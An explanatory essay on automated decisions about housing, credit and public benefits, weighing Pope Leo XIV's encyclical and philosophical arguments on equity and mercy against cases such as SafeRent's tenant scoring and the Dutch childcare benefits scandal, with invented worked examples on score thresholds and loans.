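# Automated decisions about jobs, credit and services, and the case for human mercy

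## What the critics of automated decisions object to

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, or one based mainly on the system's output. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, lenders to choose borrowers, governments to pay or stop benefits, and online companies to close accounts. Supporters say the systems are fast, inexpensive and consistent. Critics object that the process leaves no room for mercy and often gives the person affected nobody to plead with.

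Landlords use these systems as well. In the spring of 2021, Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts. Her housing voucher, a public subsidy, would have covered nearly 70 percent of her rent, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2022), which took her side in the lawsuit that followed. The management company turned her down after a screening service from SafeRent Solutions gave her a score of 324, as The Guardian reported in *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024). She then sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. Bedayn (2024), in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, quotes the reply: "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening."

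### The complaint in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV discussed refusals of this kind in his first encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. The Vatican released the roughly 42,000-word letter on 25 May 2026, according to Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026). Much of it concerns work, war, education and the history of Catholic social doctrine. The core of its argument about automated decisions is in paragraphs 102 to 105.

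In paragraph 102 of the Holy See's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo warns that institutions may leave decisions about employment, credit, access to public services and a person's reputation entirely to software that lacks compassion, mercy, forgiveness and, above all, "the hope that people are able to change". This, he writes, can create new forms of exclusion. He also warns that software that appears neutral can carry its designers' stereotypes, a danger he considers subtler.

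In paragraph 103, Leo thinks that when an institution lets an algorithm select who is worthy, and nobody bears responsibility for that judgement, political responsibility disappears along with empathy for the people turned away. He concedes that empathy "can, after all, be simulated". A program could have sent Mary Louis a warm and regretful letter. Leo would still object, because he treats compassion, mercy and forgiveness as "real political actions" that someone with authority must be able to perform, and not as a matter of tone. This part of his argument does not depend on his claim in paragraph 99 that AI systems do not know joy or pain and have no moral conscience.

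In paragraph 104, Leo argues that every technical tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimize. If a system excludes people with no possibility of appeal, he argues, the fault already lies in its design or use, and good intentions will not fix it. In paragraph 105 he asks for accountability, meaning that people can find out who must justify a decision, monitor it and remedy any harm. He does not say which court, regulator or official should ensure this. Mathias Risse, a Harvard scholar of human rights who agrees with most of the encyclical, has the same reservation about the whole document, which he finds rich in principle but lacking detail about institutions.

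These objections do not amount to a call for a ban. Leo grants in paragraph 101 that the gains in efficiency are clear, and in paragraph 106 he defends caution, and sometimes a slower pace, as compatible with progress.

The phrase about hope comes from Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, who spoke in Rome on 27 March 2023 to an annual meeting of technologists, philosophers and representatives of the Church. In his *Address to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), Francis urged caution about leaving judgements to algorithms that process data on a person's makeup and past behaviour. He said nobody should use past behaviour to deny a person the opportunity to change, and that we cannot allow algorithms to "exclude" compassion, mercy, forgiveness and hope. Leo repeats the list but says instead that the systems do not "know" these things.

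The change in wording affects how an institution could answer the objection. Francis's wording is about a procedure, so an institution could in principle satisfy it by giving an official the authority to be merciful. Leo's wording in paragraph 102 is about the machine itself, which no procedure will alter. His next paragraph, which mentions simulated empathy, returns to Francis's objection.

### How a score becomes a refusal

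The process that ended in Louis's refusal has four steps, and systems that score people in other fields work in much the same way.

Critics first object to the use of past records. Tenant-screening software draws on an applicant's employment and income, criminal record, rental history, evictions and credit, according to Shelterforce (2025), a magazine about housing. The data often lack the applicant's record of paying rent.

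Next, the software turns the records into a score that estimates how likely the person is to do something, such as fall behind on rent. Typically, a developer compares the records of many earlier people with what they went on to do, and works out which features went together with the bad outcome. Each feature gets a weight, and the software combines a new applicant's weights into one number. That number describes people with similar records as a group. If 20 in every 100 people with a certain record fell behind on rent, a perfectly calibrated score for that record would be 20 percent, but it would not show which 20 people fell behind. The Guardian found that the 11-page report SafeRent supplied in Louis's case did not explain how it had calculated her score.

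The third step is a threshold, a minimum score that somebody sets in advance. *Landmark Case Challenges AI in Housing*, a web summary of the Guardian's story and not a strong source, puts the management company's minimum at 443.

Finally, the threshold triggers an action, which in Louis's case was a refusal by email. The company may instead approve, ask for more documents or pass the file to a person.

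Setting the threshold means choosing between two kinds of mistake. A large landlord might have 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would pay reliably and 100 would not. The figures below are invented, but any informative but imperfect score produces the same pattern.

| Minimum score | Refused in total | Wrongful refusals (would have paid) | Wrongful approvals (would not have paid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90 | 50 | 60 |
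| 450 | 205 | 140 | 35 |
| 500 | 385 | 300 | 15 |

Raising the minimum from 400 to 450 spares the landlord 25 bad tenants and turns away 90 more good ones. Raising it again to 500 spares the landlord another 20 bad tenants and turns away another 160 good ones. At 450, about two thirds of the people the landlord refuses would have paid.

Which row is best depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the landlord counts one wrongful approval as five times as bad as one wrongful refusal, the weighted total is (5 × 60) + 50 = 350 at the lowest minimum, 315 at the middle one and 375 at the highest, so the middle minimum, 450, is best. Those totals leave out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. If we double the weight on wrongful refusals to include it, the totals become 400, 455 and 675, and the lowest minimum is best. Data can't settle which weighting is right. Landlords also see every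 wrongful approval as unpaid rent but never see a wrongful refusal, because the person they refused is paying rent to someone else.

Lowering the threshold is a form of leniency, but it helps everyone near the threshold at once. None of these settings would help an applicant who has a score of 324 but has paid rent on time for 16 years.

### Different systems, and different roles for people

Critics often use "algorithms" or "AI" to refer to several different kinds of system. Some systems apply fixed rules that people wrote in advance, such as refusing anyone whose income is less than three times the rent. Anyone who has the rule can check the result. Statistical scores come from past data, as described above, and the applicant may see only the number. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and can take in a case described in ordinary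 words. A language model could read the letters from Louis's landlords, whereas a fixed rule or a score can use only the items its designers chose beforehand. The system that assessed Louis combined a statistical score with a fixed rule about the minimum score.

It also matters whether the system makes the decision or advises a person who does. In a solely automated decision, no person takes a real part. In other cases, a person receives the system's output and is supposed to weigh it against other evidence. Legal rights can depend on this difference. For example, European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain solely automated decisions.

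In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a person or an automated system made a decision. SafeRent Solutions tells applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the property or its head office sets the criteria for accepting and declining, and that SafeRent's reports are a tool for the property's decision. By this account, a person made the decision about Louis, with a score as advice. But the management company's reply describes an outcome that its staff could not change. Human review requires a person with the authority to change the result, not just pass it on.

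### Four claims inside one complaint

The critics' complaint contains four claims. Each of them could be true while the others are false, and they call for different remedies.

First, critics say that automated systems make mistakes about individuals. Jacobin's *Artificial Intelligence Is Driving Discrimination in the Housing Market* (2023) describes Chris Robinson, who was 75 when he applied to a senior living community in California. According to a lawsuit, a screening program gave him a low score because of a littering conviction that belonged to a 33-year-old man of the same name in Texas. Robinson corrected the error but still lost the apartment.

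Cheap data makes such mistakes more likely. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (2022) found that most screening companies appear to rely on automated retrieval of court records, and that checking by hand can cost seven times as much. It concluded that applicants have "little to no meaningful ability" to correct errors. One reason, as the news site The Markup points out, is that a screening company has 30 days to answer a dispute, and by then the landlord may have rented the apartment to someone else. The industry's trade group told The Markup that the errors its journalists had found were not evidence of a systemic problem. The journalists could not check this because the companies do not provide their error rates.

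Better records would have solved Robinson's problem, but they would not prevent the wrongful refusals in the table above, which occur even when every record is correct.

The second claim is that the system cannot make exceptions. Louis had good evidence that the score was a poor guide in her case, but the process had no way to take it into account. Such an exception would arguably be equity, which corrects a general rule that misfits a particular case, rather than mercy, which means going easier on someone whom the rule fits. If SafeRent is right that the property sets the criteria, however, the property's owners could have authorized a manager to override the score. In that case, the rigidity was the owners' policy, and the software only made it easy to apply.

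The third objection is that automated decisions penalize people for their past. This is the claim closest to Francis's words, and it applies even to a system that makes no factual errors. ProPublica's *How Your Shadow Credit Score Could Decide Whether You Get an Apartment* describes Kim Fuller, a Maryland state employee who applied for an apartment in early 2021. A health crisis had forced her into bankruptcy eight years earlier. She had never been evicted, her salary met the requirements, and she had brought her credit score back up to 632, which counts as fair. Her case raises the question of how long a bankruptcy should count against someone.

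Her case both illustrates and complicates the claim. Her credit score recovered, which shows that a scoring system can register change once it has happened. But "hope" in Francis's sentence roughly means trusting someone before the evidence is there, and a scoring system can't do that. Legislators can also require old records to be left out. According to Shelterforce, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, for instance, stops screening companies from reporting evictions after seven years.

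The fourth claim is that nobody takes responsibility for the decision. The management company told Louis that it could not override the screening, while SafeRent says that properties make the decisions. When Louis and other tenants sued SafeRent for discrimination, its lawyers argued that the company was not liable because it did not make the final choice. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, Bedayn reports, and in November 2024 a federal judge approved a settlement. SafeRent agreed to pay more than $2.2 million and to leave its score off some reports, including those on applicants with housing vouchers. It admitted no fault, so the settlement did not establish who was responsible for refusing Louis.

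### Objections to the encyclical

Some readers thought that Leo had chosen the wrong subject. In *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), Transformer, a publication about AI, called the document "woefully dated" and compared it to an AI ethics paper from 2022. It objected that Leo concentrates on algorithmic bias, water use and control of data, and never discusses artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) or the catastrophic risks that some leading scientists expect from it. Anna Su of the University of Toronto is much more sympathetic, but she too writes, in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* (2026), that the relevant passages will "sound familiar" to anyone immersed in AI ethics debates, and that the Catholic setting is less familiar.

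This may be a fair judgement about priorities, but it is a weak reply to paragraphs 102 to 105, because the problems Leo raises still exist, as Transformer itself accepts. The charge that his argument is out of date does have force in one respect. Francis used the phrase about hope in 2023, when speaking of algorithms that process data on past behaviour, and Leo applies it to automated systems in general. The phrase fits a credit score well, but it is much less obvious that it fits a language model that can read a letter and weigh an excuse.

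Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, makes this point in his commentary *RTMH*. He argues that Leo's complaint is really about law and procedure, since statutes can't show compassion either, and that current AI can take mercy into account far better than a statute can, perhaps as well as most people. He also argues that strict rules often protect the poor, who lack connections and face undeserved mistrust. For example, he says that poor students win more places at American colleges under a standardized test than when admissions officers judge the whole person. Finally, he argues that the demand for accountability in paragraph 105 amounts to a ban, because nobody can fully explain an AI system's decision, just as nobody can fully explain a human mind.

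The last objection seems too strong. Paragraph 105 calls for someone who must justify a decision and repair its harm, and a company can appoint such a person without being able to trace every calculation. His point about procedure is harder to answer, and so is his question about why we should presume that a human decider would be more merciful. Louis's story offers a small piece of evidence that a human can be. She told Shelterforce that the property manager had known about her bad credit from the start and had said it was fine because her son's good credit would balance it out. That manager was more lenient than the score, but an applicant the manager distrusted might have fared better under the score.

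## The argument for mercy and the objections to it

The property manager's willingness to overlook Mary Louis's bad credit was equity if the manager thought she would be a safe tenant despite it, and mercy if the manager thought she was a poor risk but needed a home. Critics of automated decisions often ask for equity and mercy at once, but the arguments for them differ, and so do the objections.

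### Equity and mercy in ancient philosophy

In book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that equity (*epieikeia*) is a kind of justice that corrects the law. Every law is general, but on some subjects no general statement is right in every case, so legislators write for the usual case, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. In an unusual case, the judge should decide as the legislators would have done if they had been there. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

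On this account, equity need not be gentle, since a legislator who had foreseen a case might have wanted a harsher result. Aristotle does add at the end of the chapter that an equitable person tends to take less than their share even with the law on their side. But in *Mercy* (2003), the legal philosopher John Tasioulas finds no clear idea in Greek philosophy of a value that tempers justice even after a judge has considered every detail of the case. He traces that idea to the Roman Stoics and medieval church lawyers.

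The Stoic Seneca wrote *De Clementia* ("On Mercy") in about AD 55 for the young emperor Nero, whom he advised. He defines mercy as leniency in punishing, and also as moderation that reduces a deserved punishment. Under the second definition mercy stops short of justice, and he expects readers to object that no virtue gives anyone less than their due. Later in the work, however, he writes that a merciful judge decides by what is fair and good instead of by legal formula, and he considers the result the most just one.

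The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, connects the Greek idea with the Roman one. According to *Mercy in Context*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, she uses *epieikeia* to mean both sensitivity to the particulars of a person's situation and an inclination towards leniency. She compares the merciful judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a character through hardship and sees how an act came about. Roughly, she thinks knowing more should make a judge more lenient because a close look at how a person came to do wrong tends to reveal obstacles that other people never faced. That may often be true, but a judge who looks closely can also find a history of cruelty.

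### Two reasons to approve a loan

An invented loan example helps show the difference between equity and mercy. A bank earns 10 if the borrower repays and loses 60 if the borrower defaults. An applicant's score implies a 20 percent risk of default. The expected result is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = −4, so the bank's rule is to refuse the loan. More generally, the expected result is 10 − 70*p*, where *p* is the probability of default, so the bank breaks even when *p* is one in seven, or about 14 percent.

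Now suppose that 100 applicants have this score, and a loan officer hears all of them out. Some explain that an illness caused their missed payments and that they have recovered. Others mention that they are about to lose a job. The officer ends up with better estimates:

| Risk after the hearing | Applicants | Expected result per loan | Expected result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | +3 | +90 |
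| 20% | 40 | −4 | −160 |
| 30% | 30 | −11 | −330 |

Lending to all 100 would lose an expected 400, or 4 each, so the score was accurate for the group. But the officer can now lend to the 30 people whose risk is 10 percent, at an expected gain of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 60) = 3 on each loan. The hearings provide better information, and a bank that cared only about profit would hold them as long as each of the 100 cost less than 0.9. Lending to these 30 people is also close to what Aristotle meant by equity, since the bank would have written its rule differently if it had known about them.

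The officer has listened to the 40 people in the middle row, believes them and still thinks that one in five will default. Lending to ten of them would be mercy. On average, eight would repay, two would default and the bank would lose 40. The bank could expect to break even if it charged enough to earn 15 on each repaid loan, provided the higher price did not cause more defaults. But then the borrowers would be paying for their own risk, and few people would call that mercy. The loan would also be no kindness to the two who default, because they would end up with a debt and a worse record.

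In many of the critics' most persuasive cases, the applicant needed a decision based on better information. Louis had 16 years of rent payments to show, and Chris Robinson's file contained another man's conviction. However, the encyclical's plea for mercy, forgiveness and hope seems to go beyond more accurate estimates of risk. Taken seriously, it must also cover some of the people in the middle row.

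The hope that people can change may be a special case. Someone who has changed recently may have no evidence of it, because nobody has trusted them since. A loan to such a person, at an expected loss of 4, produces evidence that no hearing could. If the borrower repays, later lenders will see a better record. But the bank that made the loan bears the whole cost while other banks share the benefit, so banks acting alone will probably make too few such loans.

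### Murphy's dilemma

The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy (1986), in *Mercy and Legal Justice*, raised the best-known modern objection to mercy, which is that it "either undermines or collapses into justice", in the words of Bell (2008) in *Uncompromising Mercy*. Either mercy departs from justice and the merciful judge acts unjustly, which is a vice, or it is part of justice and the word adds nothing. For example, a judge might shorten a sentence because prison would be unusually hard on the offender. Murphy would say that the judge is working out what the offender deserves, which is part of doing justice. He suspects that people who call this mercy have too simple an idea of justice.

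The loan example has the same structure. The bank is applying its own policy properly when the officer lends to people whose risk is 10 percent, but somebody loses when the officer lends to people whose risk is 20 percent.

Murphy's objection is strongest where an official has a duty to punish. *Mercy in Context* describes a defendant who has committed a premeditated murder, for which the law requires 50 years in prison. She once won a military medal for bravery, which has no bearing on her guilt and which the sentencing rules do not recognize. Sceptics argue that a judge who shortened her sentence would treat other offenders unequally and diminish the victim's moral standing. Nussbaum and other defenders of mercy would reply that the rules leave out something that matters about her.

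Private people have more freedom than courts to show mercy. The same essay adapts an example from the philosopher Antony Duff, in which Fred discovers that George, his friend and business partner, has been embezzling from their firm. Fred storms over to George's house and finds him in tears because his husband has just died. Fred could decently let the matter go, whereas a criminal court would treat the death as irrelevant. Tasioulas gives the standard case of private mercy, in which a creditor forgives the debt of someone too poor to pay. The creditor has a right to the money but no duty to collect it, so forgiving the debt wrongs nobody.

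A bank deciding whether to make a loan is more like the creditor than the judge. Justice does not require it to turn down risky applicants, and an owner who knowingly lends at a loss does nothing unjust, but an employee who does so without permission is giving away other people's money. Officials who pay public benefits are more like the judge, because the law sets who qualifies and taxpayers provide the money. Murphy's objection is therefore a greater problem for merciful governments than for merciful banks.

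Tasioulas thinks the objection fails even in criminal cases. In his view, treating every morally relevant fact as a matter of justice begs the question, because a fact can also be a reason for charity. A deprived upbringing or sincere repentance may justify a lighter punishment than the offender deserves. On this view, justice and mercy are separate values that sometimes conflict. A sceptic can reply, following the philosopher Philippa Foot, that calling an act unjust already implies that nobody should do it. That reply depends heavily on the meaning of "unjust", and people do sometimes describe a pardon as both undeserved and right.

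### Judging each case on its own merits

Even if mercy is sometimes right, it doesn't follow that a human must make the decision. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues for human judgement by appeal to individual justice, the idea that a decider should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalizing from them. Roughly, he argues that some decisions call for individual justice, and that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it because algorithms can only generalize.

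Several writers on criminal justice draw a similar contrast. Geddes (2022) writes in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms get their authority from facts about populations, whereas the law has traditionally relied on a careful evaluation of the person. In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Dancy (2026) notes that having experienced parental neglect or domestic violence can raise an offender's risk score, and warns that such scores may treat people as predestined to commit crime. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that fairer or more accurate predictions would not be enough, because punishing people on the basis of predictions violates their right to be treated as individuals.

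Ordinary people seem to have the same worry. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments, reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, in which people read about automated decisions that went against someone, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. Participants raised concerns about arbitrariness, generalization and indignity. The researchers also compared several ways of explaining the decisions and found that there may be no best way. The experiments are evidence of what people find unjust, but they don't establish whether those people are right.

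Humans generalize too, which is one difficulty for Binns's argument. A loan officer who believes an applicant's story about an illness is relying on experience with other applicants and their stories. The example's 10 percent estimate is as statistical as the 20 percent it replaced, but it describes a narrower group. Binns's argument works better for decisions that are not predictions. An official deciding whether caring for a dying parent excuses a missed deadline cannot get the answer from statistics.

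Binns also acknowledges that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that organizations can create new inequities by applying human judgement unevenly. For example, if a bank gives a hearing only to applicants who complain, it will mostly help confident people with time to spare.

Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan start from a weaker premise in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, that any rule drawn from data, however accurate, will be wrong about some people through no fault of theirs. A decision-maker should therefore not presume that the rule suits the person at hand, and should take care to exclude the possibility that this person is an exception before applying it. The more harm the decision could do, the more care is due. They propose considering how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its output is and how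 serious the harm would be. On this view, a bank might refuse a store card after a brief check, but a government would have to look much harder before stopping someone's only income.

Their argument doesn't require a human decision-maker, since software that could check for exceptions well enough would satisfy the right. The right they defend is closer to equity than to mercy. In the loan example, it would help the 30 applicants whose risk was lower than their score suggested, but not the 40 whose risk really was 20 percent.

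Looking more closely can also hurt people. Suppose the bank approves another 100 applicants, all with a score of 10 percent. If 80 of them have a risk of 5 percent and 20 have a risk of 30 percent, the score is right on average, but an officer who considered each case individually would refuse the 20. Cen and Raghavan frame the right they propose as a protection against harm, but a bank that had paid for a way to assess individual risk more closely would have good reason to use it on everyone.

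### A decider who could be in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that some decisions should stay with people even if machines become more accurate. Their premise is that in a democracy, people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgement, so that the two sides could always have changed places. They call this role-reversibility. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of god" because the juror could also stand trial, whereas a machine could not. The argument does not depend on people getting better results than machines, a claim they expect to become less convincing as the technology improves.

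Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later connected role-reversibility with mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a UConn School of Law note on a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February, makes the more cautious claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, because mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

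Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility matters only because of the ends it serves, and that a legal system with AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. If the aim is to stop judges from being careless with other people's lives, for example, strict testing and a good appeals process might work as well. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that self-rule is one of those ends, and that no test of accuracy would provide it.

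The argument is also hard to extend beyond juries. Jurors come from the same public as defendants, but a loan officer may never have missed a payment, and the owner of a large rental company is unlikely to apply for one of its apartments. If role-reversibility were a strict requirement, many human deciders would fail it. Nero would fail it too, since nobody in Rome was less likely to face a judge, yet Seneca thought mercy suited emperors most of all. He expected it of them partly because everyone has done wrong at some time. A decider who remembers this might be merciful even when in no danger of being judged.

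A bank could try to automate mercy by programming its software to approve, at random, ten of every 40 applicants whose risk of default is 20 percent. Those ten would get the same loans that a merciful officer could have given them. Tasioulas would deny that the software was merciful, because he thinks leniency counts as mercy only when a person shows it for the right reasons, such as concern for someone's plight. But the managers who wrote the policy might have had such reasons, and it is not clear what the borrowers would be missing.

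### The need for a hearing

Cary Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, expects automation to make American government more accurate and more accountable, but worries that it will also make government colder. He argues that people facing a decision that could greatly affect their lives need someone to listen to them and acknowledge their predicament. He adds that research on procedural justice shows that the way officials treat people affects whether those people see the results as legitimate.

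American law gives little weight to the need for human empathy. To decide how much process an agency owes someone, courts use the test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs the private interest at stake, the potential to reduce errors and the burden on the government. A good automated system could do well on errors and costs even if no human listened to the people affected. Coglianese therefore suggests that courts define a right to human empathy. Agencies might then need staff to talk with and help people facing important decisions, even if software made those decisions.

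He thinks automation could even free up staff for this work. According to one study he cites, US federal employees spend about 2 percent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies, which is less than an hour a week. Penn Today's *The right to human empathy in an automated state* summarizes his view that automation could make dealing with governments more humane if they plan it well.

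Coglianese opposes a right to a human decision because human decisions are so uneven. He cites a 2011 study of the 15 most active judges in one office of the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits. Some granted fewer than 10 percent of claims, and others more than 90 percent. Differences between the claims may explain some of that range but are unlikely to explain all of it.

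Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has similar doubts in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He finds that such a right isn't justified in general by accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, or harm to others. He would usually prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. But calibration alone is a fairly weak protection. The score in the loan example is perfectly calibrated, because 20 of the 100 applicants would default, yet it misstates the risk for 60 of them.

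A different weakness of Coglianese's proposal is that it separates listening from deciding. A sympathetic official with no power over the result would have done little for Louis, and could have made the refusal feel worse. The official would need at least the authority to send a case back when the applicant tells them something new.

Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022) that the law should protect empathy. She notes that people make honest mistakes on government forms, especially when they struggle with computers or official language. Officials have often been able to forgive such mistakes, but she argues that this is disappearing as governments automate. She wants better forms and assistance, and she wants good-faith mistakes to be forgiven, though only in limited circumstances.

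Governments can write this kind of forgiveness into law. In 2018, France enacted a "right to make mistakes", under which people who make a first error in good faith can generally correct it without a penalty. The law answers part of Ranchordás's complaint without relying on anyone's kindness, although someone still has to judge whether the person acted in good faith.

### Who receives mercy, and who pays for it

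If the bank's officer may give merciful loans to only ten of the 40 people with a risk of 20 percent, 30 will go without. A lottery would give each of the 40 a one-in-four chance. An officer who chooses may favor people who tell their story well or who remind the officer of a relative. Discretion of this kind has been abused in criminal justice. Tasioulas lists rulers and officials who let offenders off in return for bribes or deference, or to relieve labor shortages in distant colonies. He also describes the work of the historian Douglas Hay, who argued that the propertied class in eighteenth-century England used mercy to persuade poorer people that its rule was legitimate.

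The philosopher Ross Harrison objects on principle, arguing that the state must treat like cases alike and that mercy means being free not to. Tasioulas replies that mercy need not be a whim, because it has grounds, such as repentance, that can recur from one case to the next. His reply makes mercy easier to defend, but also easier to turn into a rule. If illness is a good reason to overlook missed payments, a bank can set its software to ignore payments missed during a documented illness. Everyone who qualifies would benefit, including people who would never have thought to ask. The seven-year limit on reporting evictions in the United States is leniency of this kind.

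Rules of this kind are probably the best way to provide leniency for hardships that legislators and managers can foresee. They do not remove the need for discretion, because Aristotle's point applies to them too. A rule about documented illness, for example, will miss an applicant who was too ill to see a doctor. Some public laws include a hardship clause for such cases, which lets officials depart from a rule when its effect would be disproportionate.

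Both discretion and lenient rules can harm people outside the case. The blog Futility Closet (2024) pairs Murphy's dilemma with a speech from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, in which the strict deputy Angelo says that he shows pity by being just, "For then I pity those I do not know", meaning the people an offender would go on to injure. Murphy similarly worries that a judge may be so moved by the offender in court that he forgets the other citizens whom the law protects.

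In the loan example, ten merciful loans cost 40. If the bank recovers this from 400 other borrowers, each will pay an extra 0.1, and some of them will be poorer than the people it helped. Its shareholders could pay instead, and if they have agreed to this, nobody has much reason to complain. A government could also cover the expected loss of 4 on each loan. That seems fairest when the aim is to give people a second chance, because the benefits go well beyond one bank and voters can see what they are paying for. The worst arrangement is to let an employee decide privately, case by case, whose money to spend and on whom.

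Strict rules also harm third parties. When the bank refuses all 100 applicants without a hearing, the 30 with a risk of 10 percent lose a loan because other people with similar records tend to default. Hearing all 100 is profitable if each hearing costs less than 0.9. If each costs 2, the bank spends 200 to earn 90, and a bank interested only in profit will go back to refusing everyone. To treat those 30 people correctly, the owners would have to give up 110. The case for asking the owners to pay for this is stronger than the case for asking them to pay for mercy, because the 30 applicants meet the bank's own standard and are asking only for a chance to prove it.

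## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax office made tens of thousands of parents repay large sums of childcare benefit, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill, and treated many of them as fraudsters. Most were on low incomes, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The affair brought down the government in January 2021. Dutch parliamentary investigators mostly blamed people, although many abroad know the affair as a story about an algorithm, as Amnesty's title suggests.

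*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) is the fullest account of the scandal. A committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, wrote it after questioning ministers and senior officials under oath.

### Payment first, checks later

Childcare benefit began in 2005. The benefits service, a department of the tax office, paid it in advance, and parents used it to pay a nursery or childminder. They had to pay part of the bill themselves, which was called their own contribution. The benefit was larger for people with lower incomes, so the poorest families generally had to repay the most if the service later asked for the money back.

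For the first several years, the service had an inadequate computer system and checked applications only after paying, sometimes up to five years later. By then most families had spent the money on childcare.

In 2013, Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and health benefits. Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance, promised more checks before payment and warned parliament that honest people might have to wait longer for their money. His ministry gave the service €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it cut unjustified benefit payments by the same amount each year. The service's managers worked to that target until 2019.

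### How the service chose whom to check

A new computer system, in use from 2011, let the service check more applications before paying. Part of it, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the risk classification model, scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, so a high score could mean a suspected honest mistake as well as suspected fraud. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen indicators. It did not itself set anyone's benefit to zero; officials checked the selected applications by hand and could ask parents for more evidence.

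One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that non-Dutch applicants received higher risk scores as a result. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was improper and discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. It later fined the tax office €2.75 million for its use of nationality and €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

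A model of this kind can also reinforce old suspicions. If officials have looked hardest at families without Dutch citizenship, they will have found more of those families' mistakes, and a model trained on the results will select more such families. It is unclear how much this happened in the Dutch case.

Besides using the model, the tax office chose which parents to check by investigating their childcare providers. In 2013, it set up a team to catch people who organized large-scale fraud, and the team investigated nurseries and childminding agencies. When it suspected one, the tax office could stop the benefit of every parent who used it before examining any individual family. Senior officials called this an "80/20" approach because they assumed that 80 percent of the parents were at fault and 20 percent were not. The committee found no data behind those figures.

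In CAF 11, the best-known of these cases, the service pursued the parents even after investigators, in consultation with prosecutors, had concluded that the childcare provider was not committing fraud. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on the case covered 232 families.

### How a small shortfall became a large debt

If officials found a fault, such as parents not having paid their full contribution, they set the benefit for the whole year to zero and demanded all of it back. The Dutch call this the all-or-nothing approach.

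In an invented example, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, and the benefit covers 90 percent of that, or €10,800. The parents should pay the remaining €1,200 but manage to pay only €900.

| How officials treat the missing €300 | What the family owes |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing approach | €10,800 |
| Collecting only the unpaid contribution, as tax officials proposed in 2014 | €300 |
| Benefit in proportion to costs paid, the rule since 25 December 2019 | €270 |

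The last figure is lower than €300 because the parents have paid €11,700 of the bill, and 90 percent of that is €10,530. They have received €270 too much.

The family then had to find a way to repay the money. People who owed money could ask for a personal payment plan, under which the tax office set a monthly amount they could afford. After two years, the office stopped collecting the remaining debt, although it could still deduct that debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three years. If our family could afford €50 a month, it would pay €1,200 over the two years and might never have to pay much of the rest.

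Officials refused a personal repayment plan if they thought the debt was due to intent or gross negligence. A family that owed €10,800 then had to repay it in 24 equal installments of €450 a month. If it had made the same mistake three years in a row, it would owe €32,400, or €1,350 a month. The tax office could seize the cars of people who fell behind or force the sale of their homes. People judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence could also be unable to get help with their debts.

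The personal plan was a form of leniency that the rules already allowed. Officials refused about two thirds of requests for one on grounds of intent or gross negligence, according to notes the state secretary received in 2019. Many of those decisions had no second assessor, and a common reason was that parents had reported the end of their childcare late. Officials applied the label "intent or gross negligence" to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later examined a sample and found that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020, because officials had not properly recorded or explained their reasons or because there was no clear intent or gross negligence.

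In a February 2016 memo, officials proposed to label, without any check, everyone who owed more than €3,000, to deal quickly with 7,000 requests for a payment plan. When the committee reported, it was still unclear whether the service had acted on the proposal.

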